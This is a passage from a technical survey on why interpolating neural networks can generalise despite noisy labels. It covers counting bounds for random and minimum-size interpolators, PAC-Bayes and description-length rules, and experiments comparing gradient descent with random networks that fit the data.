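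Their numerical illustration uses the infinite-width kernel instead of a network. In three dimensions, with a smooth true function, the kernel predictor's average excess risk fell from 14.3% of the noise variance at 250 examples to 0.55% at 4,000, while the predictor fitted the noise almost completely.

The theorem shows that a fixed input dimension does not by itself prevent a trained ReLU network from overfitting benignly. It is weak evidence about networks in use, which start without such caps and may change their features substantially during training. In the theorem's network, the initial weights already determine which units learn the rule and which store exceptions. Park and colleagues leave open whether localised units can develop during training from initial weights that do not depend on n, and whether the result extends to ordinary gradient steps or to inputs that are not spread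 evenly over a sphere.

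## Guarantees for deep networks chosen for simplicity or at random

Most proofs about interpolation so far concern networks with a single hidden layer, because gradient descent on deeper networks is very hard to analyse outside the kernel regime. Some theorists have therefore replaced gradient descent with rules whose possible outcomes they can count. One rule picks the smallest network that fits every training label. Another, called guess-and-check, repeatedly draws all the weights at random until the network fits every label. Neither rule is practical for a large data set, but both have guarantees for deep networks with noisy labels, which very few other methods have.

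### Counting when the labels are correct

In *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024) analysed guess-and-check for correct labels. They assume that a small network, the teacher, gives every input its true label. Let p be the probability that a network with random weights computes the same function as the teacher. A network that matches the teacher fits any correctly labelled training set, so guess-and-check usually stops within a small multiple of 1/p draws. In effect, it chooses from about 1/p classifiers drawn independently of the data.

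A classifier with an error above e fits n independent examples with probability less than exp(−en). Once n is well above ln(1/p)/e, it is therefore unlikely that any of these 1/p classifiers both fits the data and has an error above e. The full result is that the error is at most e, with probability at least 1−δ, if n exceeds

( ln(1/p) + 3 ln(2/δ) ) / e.

The number of weights matters only through its effect on p, which can be surprisingly large because many settings of the weights compute the same function. Buzaglo and colleagues compare this to computer programs written as long strings of random bits, where the computer ignores everything after the first end marker. A program that needs 20 bits, including the marker, appears with probability at least 2⁻²⁰ however long the strings are.

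In a network, unused hidden units correspond to the ignored bits. Suppose that every parameter takes one of Q values, including zero, and that each unit has a scaling factor that multiplies its weighted input. A random network copies the teacher if some of its units have the teacher's parameters and all other units have a scaling factor and bias of zero. Each unused unit therefore fixes only two parameters, and its many weights can take any value. If layer l has d_l units in the random network and d*_l in the teacher,

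log₂(1/p) ≤ Σ ( d*_l d*_{l−1} + 2d_l ) log₂ Q.

For example, if the teacher has 100 inputs and two hidden layers of 20 units, the random network has two hidden layers of 1,000 units, and Q = 4, then the right-hand side is about 12,800 bits. The random network's 1.1 million parameters take 2.2 million bits to write down. An error of at most 10% then requires about 89,000 examples, instead of the 15 million that a count of all the parameters would give.

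Nobody knows whether real tasks have such small teachers. Buzaglo and colleagues calculate that their bound would match ResNet18's 30% error on ImageNet if a teacher with an eighth of the network's channels (about 241,000 parameters) labelled every image correctly, but they have no way to check whether such a teacher exists.

### Counting when some labels are wrong

When some labels are wrong, a network that fits all the labels must also store the errors. The counting argument still works if such networks are not too rare.

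Suppose the flips are independent of the inputs and affect a fraction ρ of the n training labels. A fixed network with clean error c fits the training set only if it is wrong on every flipped example and right on all the others. The probability of this is

c^(ρn) (1−c)^((1−ρ)n) = 2^(−n[H(ρ) + D(ρ‖c)]),

where H(ρ) is the entropy of one flip and D(ρ‖c) = ρ log₂(ρ/c) + (1−ρ) log₂((1−ρ)/(1−c)). D is zero when c equals ρ and positive otherwise. Now suppose that at least a share 2^(−nH(ρ)) of all weight settings fits the training set, ignoring smaller factors. Dividing the first quantity by the second shows that networks with clean error c make up on average at most about 2^(−nD(ρ‖c)) of the fitting ones.

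With ρ = 0.1 and 10,000 examples, this share is about 2⁻¹⁵⁷ for a clean error of 15% and 2⁻²⁹⁸ for one of 5%. Nearly all fitting networks therefore have a clean error close to 10% and a noisy error close to 2ρ(1−ρ), or 18%, as for the nearest-neighbour rule. Networks with a much lower clean error are rare among them because a network that is seldom wrong is unlikely to be wrong on all the flipped examples. A typical interpolator's clean error stays near 10% as the amount of data grows, so it is not benign.

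If the flips depend on the inputs, this calculation fails, but a weaker one still works. A fixed network with noisy error R fits n noisy examples with probability (1−R)ⁿ, whatever the pattern of noise. Dividing by 2^(−nH(ρ)) gives a share that vanishes as n grows if

R > 1 − 2^(−H(ρ)).

At ρ = 0.1, this limit on noisy error is about 28%. The clean error can be up to 10 points higher, or 38%, because the noisy labels may now match the network's mistakes. At ρ = 0.2, the limit is 39%, which is also the best guarantee that a compression bound could give for an interpolator.

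### Storing the flips in few weights

The argument also needs a proof that networks fitting the training data are common enough. Harel and colleagues proved this for fully connected networks whose inputs and weights are all 0 or 1. Each unit multiplies its weighted input by a scaling factor of −1, 0 or 1, adds a whole-number bias, and outputs 1 if the result is positive. A small teacher network of the same type gives the true labels.

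Recording which labels are wrong takes about nH(ρ) bits, as in the compression bounds, and each weight here holds one bit. A network design that can store any pattern of errors therefore needs roughly nH(ρ) weights, or about 23,500 for 50,000 examples with 10% of the labels wrong. Harel and colleagues construct a 14-layer network that needs only slightly more.

Their construction uses a pseudorandom generator, which expands a short seed into a long table with one entry, 0 or 1, for every possible input. For any pattern of flips, some seed produces a table that matches it on all the training inputs. The network stores that seed in its weights and computes the table entry for whatever input it receives. A short seed is enough because a random table in which each entry is 1 with probability ρ matches a given pattern with probability about 2^(−nH(ρ)). A list of somewhat more than 2^(nH(ρ)) such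 tables therefore usually contains a match, and its position in the list takes about nH(ρ) bits to write down.

Two more layers reverse the teacher's answer wherever the table entry is 1. In a larger random network, scaling factors of zero switch off all the other units. The share of fitting networks is then at least 2^(−nH(ρ)), up to a factor that depends on the number of units, not the number of weights. This construction serves only to count fitting networks, and a typical fitting network need not contain a copy of the teacher or a table of errors.

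The same counting argument applies to the smallest fitting network. It has at most about nH(ρ) weights, so there are only about 2^(nH(ρ)) candidates. Harel and colleagues use a related argument based on mutual information to prove that the expected noisy error of both rules approaches 2ρ(1−ρ) for independent noise and is at most about 1 − 2^(−H(ρ)) for arbitrary noise.

For independent noise, the clean error therefore increases by the same amount as the noise rate, as it did in Mallinar and colleagues' image experiments. The agreement is suggestive, but those experiments used gradient descent and continuous weights.

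The theorem requires n to be much larger than d² log d, where d is the number of input bits. For black-and-white MNIST images, d² log d is about 5.9 million, but MNIST has only 60,000 training images. The theorem also requires n to be much smaller than 2^(d/2), so that the same input rarely appears twice with opposite labels. The networks need at least 16 layers and a width of more than about n^(3/4).

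For arbitrary noise, switching off so many units also adds a large error term to the bound on a random interpolator. This term is proportional to the number of units times a logarithm, divided by n. With 15 hidden layers of n^(3/4) units each, and ignoring constants, it is about 7, or 700%, at a million examples. It falls to 10% only at about 10¹⁵ examples.

More precise weights weaken the result for arbitrary noise. If each weight can take Q values, the limit on noisy error becomes 1 − Q^(−H(ρ)), because the construction still stores one bit per weight but fixing each weight now takes log₂ Q bits. With four values, the limit is below 50% only if fewer than 11% of the labels are wrong. With 16-bit weights, that threshold falls to about 0.7%.

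### Continuous weights and corrupted regression labels

If weights can take any real value, a random network has zero probability of matching a given small network exactly. In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) therefore let each weight vary within a small interval and measure the volume of the weight settings that still fit. They study fully connected ReLU networks of width W and depth D, and draw the weights uniformly from the settings in a bounded range that fit all n labels to within a tolerance τ.

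The task is regression, and an adversary who has seen the inputs may change up to m labels by a bounded amount. Madhow and Wang assume that a smaller network of width w and depth d comes within τ/2 of the true function everywhere. They measure error as the probability that a prediction differs from the true function by more than τ, so their result is a direct guarantee on clean error. With high probability, the error is at most

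Õ( W(wD + m)d / n ),

where Õ hides constants and logarithms.

The formula comes from counting weights. Four ReLU units can make a narrow bump in the function, which is enough to fit one corrupted label. Spreading m bumps over D layers adds about 4m/D units to each layer, so a network of width u ≈ w + 4m/D can fit all the labels. To embed this network in one of width W, about uW weights per layer must lie in small prescribed intervals, including the weights that keep unused units switched off.

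Over D layers, this restricts about W(wD + 4m) weights, and each restriction reduces the volume of fitting networks by at most some factor q. A network with error t fits the uncorrupted labels with probability about exp(−tn), so bad networks are rare among the fitting ones once tn exceeds the number of restricted weights times ln q. The factor d comes from ln q, because the effect of a small change to a weight can grow exponentially through d layers.

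If the number of corrupted labels m grows sufficiently more slowly than n, the error goes to zero even though the network fits every corrupted label. The large network has to grow to fit them, but its width can stay fixed if its depth grows in proportion to m. If a fixed fraction ρ of the labels is wrong, the term in m keeps the bound from falling below order Õ(Wρ), treating the small network's size as constant. An error probability cannot exceed 1, so the bound is vacuous once the width W reaches 1/ρ, even ignoring the hidden factors. This happens at a width of 10 when ρ = 0.1. At a width of 512, the bound is vacuous unless fewer than 0.2% of the labels are wrong.

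The bound is weak even when few labels are wrong. Suppose that W = 100, D = 10, w = 5 and d = 3, and that 50 of 50,000 labels are wrong. The expression is then 100 × (50 + 50) × 3 / 50,000 = 0.6 before including the hidden logarithm, which alone is more than 10.

The factor W arises because these networks have no scaling factors, so switching off a unit requires restricting about u weights. In Harel and colleagues' networks, it requires restricting only a single scaling factor. Madhow and Wang also point out that their floor holds only over a range of sample sizes. The guarantee contains log n, so at a fixed noise rate it eventually grows without limit as n increases. It therefore does not prove tempered overfitting, which concerns the limit of large samples.

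### Trading training errors against complexity

All the rules above fit every wrong label. A rule based on minimum description length can leave some labels unfitted. Given a prior P over classifiers, it chooses the classifier h that minimises

n H(training error of h) + λ log₂(1/P(h)).

The first term is roughly the number of bits needed to list the training labels that h gets wrong, and the second is λ times the number of bits needed to describe h. At λ = 1, the rule minimises the total number of bits. Encoding the labels that a simple classifier gets wrong in a more complicated classifier then takes as many bits as listing them separately, so the rule gives no special protection against memorising them.

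In the worst case, memorising the labels can even take fewer bits than using a simple classifier and listing its mistakes. Suppose one simple classifier has a noisy error of 10%, and each classifier in a long list has a noisy error of 25%, with independent mistakes. Listing the simple classifier's mistakes takes 0.469 bits per example. Each classifier in the list fits all n labels with probability 0.75ⁿ, so one of roughly the first (1/0.75)ⁿ is likely to fit them by luck. Writing down its position in the list takes only 0.415 bits per example, so the rule chooses it over the simple classifier, even though the simple classifier is more accurate.

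Zhu, Ohannessian and Srebro (2026), in *Overfitting and Generalizing with (PAC) Bayesian Prediction in Noisy Binary Classification*, analysed a version for randomised classifiers and continuous priors. This PAC-Bayes rule chooses the distribution Q that minimises

n H(average training error of Q) + λ KL(Q‖P).

They compare the rule's noisy error with L*, the lowest noisy error that any distribution at a bounded divergence from the prior achieves. For every fixed λ, they find the exact limit of the rule's worst-case noisy error as n grows. At λ = 1, this limit is 1 − 2^(−H(L*)), the same expression as for random interpolators under arbitrary noise. The table applies their formulas to L* = 10%.

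| λ | Worst-case noisy error in the limit |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 96% |
| 0.5 | 48% |
| 1 | 28% |
| 2 | 17% |
| 5 | 12% |
| 10 | 11% |

No fixed λ brings the worst case down to L*, so λ must grow with the sample. If Q* is the distribution that achieves L*, the rule's expected noisy error exceeds L* by at most a constant times

1/λ + λ( KL(Q*‖P) + log n )/n + √( log³n / n ),

provided that L* is not close to 50%. The first two terms balance when λ = √(n/(KL(Q*‖P) + log n)), which is of order √n up to a logarithm. More generally, the error approaches L* or better if λ grows without limit but more slowly than n/log n. If λ grows faster than n, the worst-case error approaches 50% because Q stays too close to the prior.

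The theorem covers any prior, including one uniform over the weights of a deep network. In Buzaglo and colleagues' setting, Q* can be uniform over all weight settings that compute the teacher, and its divergence from the prior is log₂(1/p). With the earlier example's figure of about 12,800 bits and 50 million training examples, the best λ is about 62 and the three terms total about 0.05, before the constant. With 50,000 examples, the best λ is about 2 and the bound is vacuous. The numerical PAC-Bayes certificates described earlier are far tighter at ordinary sample sizes, but each applies to one trained network and does not predict its error in advance.

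Zhu, Ohannessian and Srebro also show that the rule with λ = 1 is a standard Bayesian procedure. It assumes independent label flips, estimates their rate from the data and applies Bayes' rule. Replacing the uniform prior on the flip rate with any other fixed prior does not change the result in the limit. Other values of λ correspond to a prior on the flip rate that changes with the sample size, which is hard to justify as a belief about the noise. The worst-case lower bounds also hold for full Bayesian prediction, which averages over possible flip rates. It is not known whether matching upper bounds hold for it too.

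These guarantees assume that the learner finds the exact minimiser, but nobody knows how to find it for a large deep network. The minimiser has the form of a Gibbs distribution over weights, so the Langevin training that Maurer and colleagues studied may approximate it under suitable conditions.

### Random networks compared with trained ones

The results for random interpolators would be more relevant to deep learning if gradient descent found similar networks. According to the volume hypothesis, it does, because among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well fill much more volume than those that do not. Most reasonable training methods would therefore find a setting that generalises well.

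Several experiments support the hypothesis. In *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, Zhang (2022) estimated these volumes for a small network that learned to separate points on spirals. Among the weight settings with no training errors, those that filled the most volume had very high test accuracy, which increased with depth.

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) describes earlier comparisons with "poisoned" networks, trained on the original data plus extra examples with wrong labels. The paper argues that volume can explain why ordinary training on the original data alone never finds such networks.

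Other evidence shows a clear difference between trained and random networks. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, used gradient descent to train 2,000 small convolutional networks on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. They compared these with random networks that also fitted the 16 labels. When the initial weights were drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, as in an earlier study that supported the volume hypothesis, average test accuracy was 83.6% for gradient descent and 82.8% for random networks. With standard initial weights, gradient descent reached 96.3%, while the accuracy of the random networks hardly changed.

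Peleg and Hein explain that large initial weights produce large outputs. The loss is then close to zero as soon as the network fits every label, so training nearly stops before it can improve the network further. They also found that wider networks generalised better after gradient descent but not after random sampling. Greater depth lowered accuracy about equally for both methods.

In one simple model, gradient descent is provably better than guess-and-check. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) study the problem of recovering a low-rank matrix (one whose rows are combinations of a few patterns) from a few measurements. The learner writes its estimate as a product of weight matrices, one for each layer of a network. As the layers get wider, the entries of a random product become independent Gaussian numbers, so fitting the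 measurements gives no information about the rest of the matrix. Guess-and-check therefore falls to the level of chance, while earlier work had proved that gradient descent succeeds with two layers and very small initial weights.

Depth has the opposite effect, because a product of many random matrices is close to a rank-one matrix. As layers are added, the probability that guess-and-check recovers a rank-one matrix approaches one. The proof for width keeps the required fit to the data fixed as the width grows, and the proof for depth covers only linear networks. Buzaglo and colleagues' theorem is consistent with the result for width, because their bound also gets weaker as the random network gets wider.

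Guess-and-check is too slow for more than a few dozen examples. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, reached 600 examples with the Wang–Landau algorithm, a method from statistical physics. The algorithm takes a random walk through weight settings and is less likely to move to a combination of training and test accuracy that it has already visited often. The corrections needed to visit all combinations equally often show how many weight settings produce each one. The table shows test accuracy for their basic network, which has binary weights.

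| Data | Training examples | Typical random interpolator | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST (images of clothes) | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient descent generally shrinks as data increase. They suggest this explains the conflicting results, since Peleg and Hein used at most 32 examples, while Yang and colleagues, whose 2026 study supported the volume hypothesis, used many more.

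The conclusion depends partly on how one measures gradient descent's advantage. On MNIST, the gap in accuracy fell from 30 to 13.5 percentage points, but the ratio of the random network's error to that of gradient descent rose from 1.7 to 2.2. On Fashion-MNIST, this ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4, so the advantage shrank by either measure. The networks were small, and 600 examples are very few for deep learning.

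Peleg and Hein, Alexander and colleagues, and Pakman and colleagues all used correct labels. Gradient descent and random sampling could differ more when some labels are wrong, because a network can fit the wrong labels in many ways and training may favour those that affect few other inputs. Harel and colleagues' theorem predicts that the clean error of random interpolators should approach ρ under independent noise. If a trained network of the same type fitted every label and its clean error stayed well below ρ on large data sets, gradient descent would have found a very atypical interpolator.
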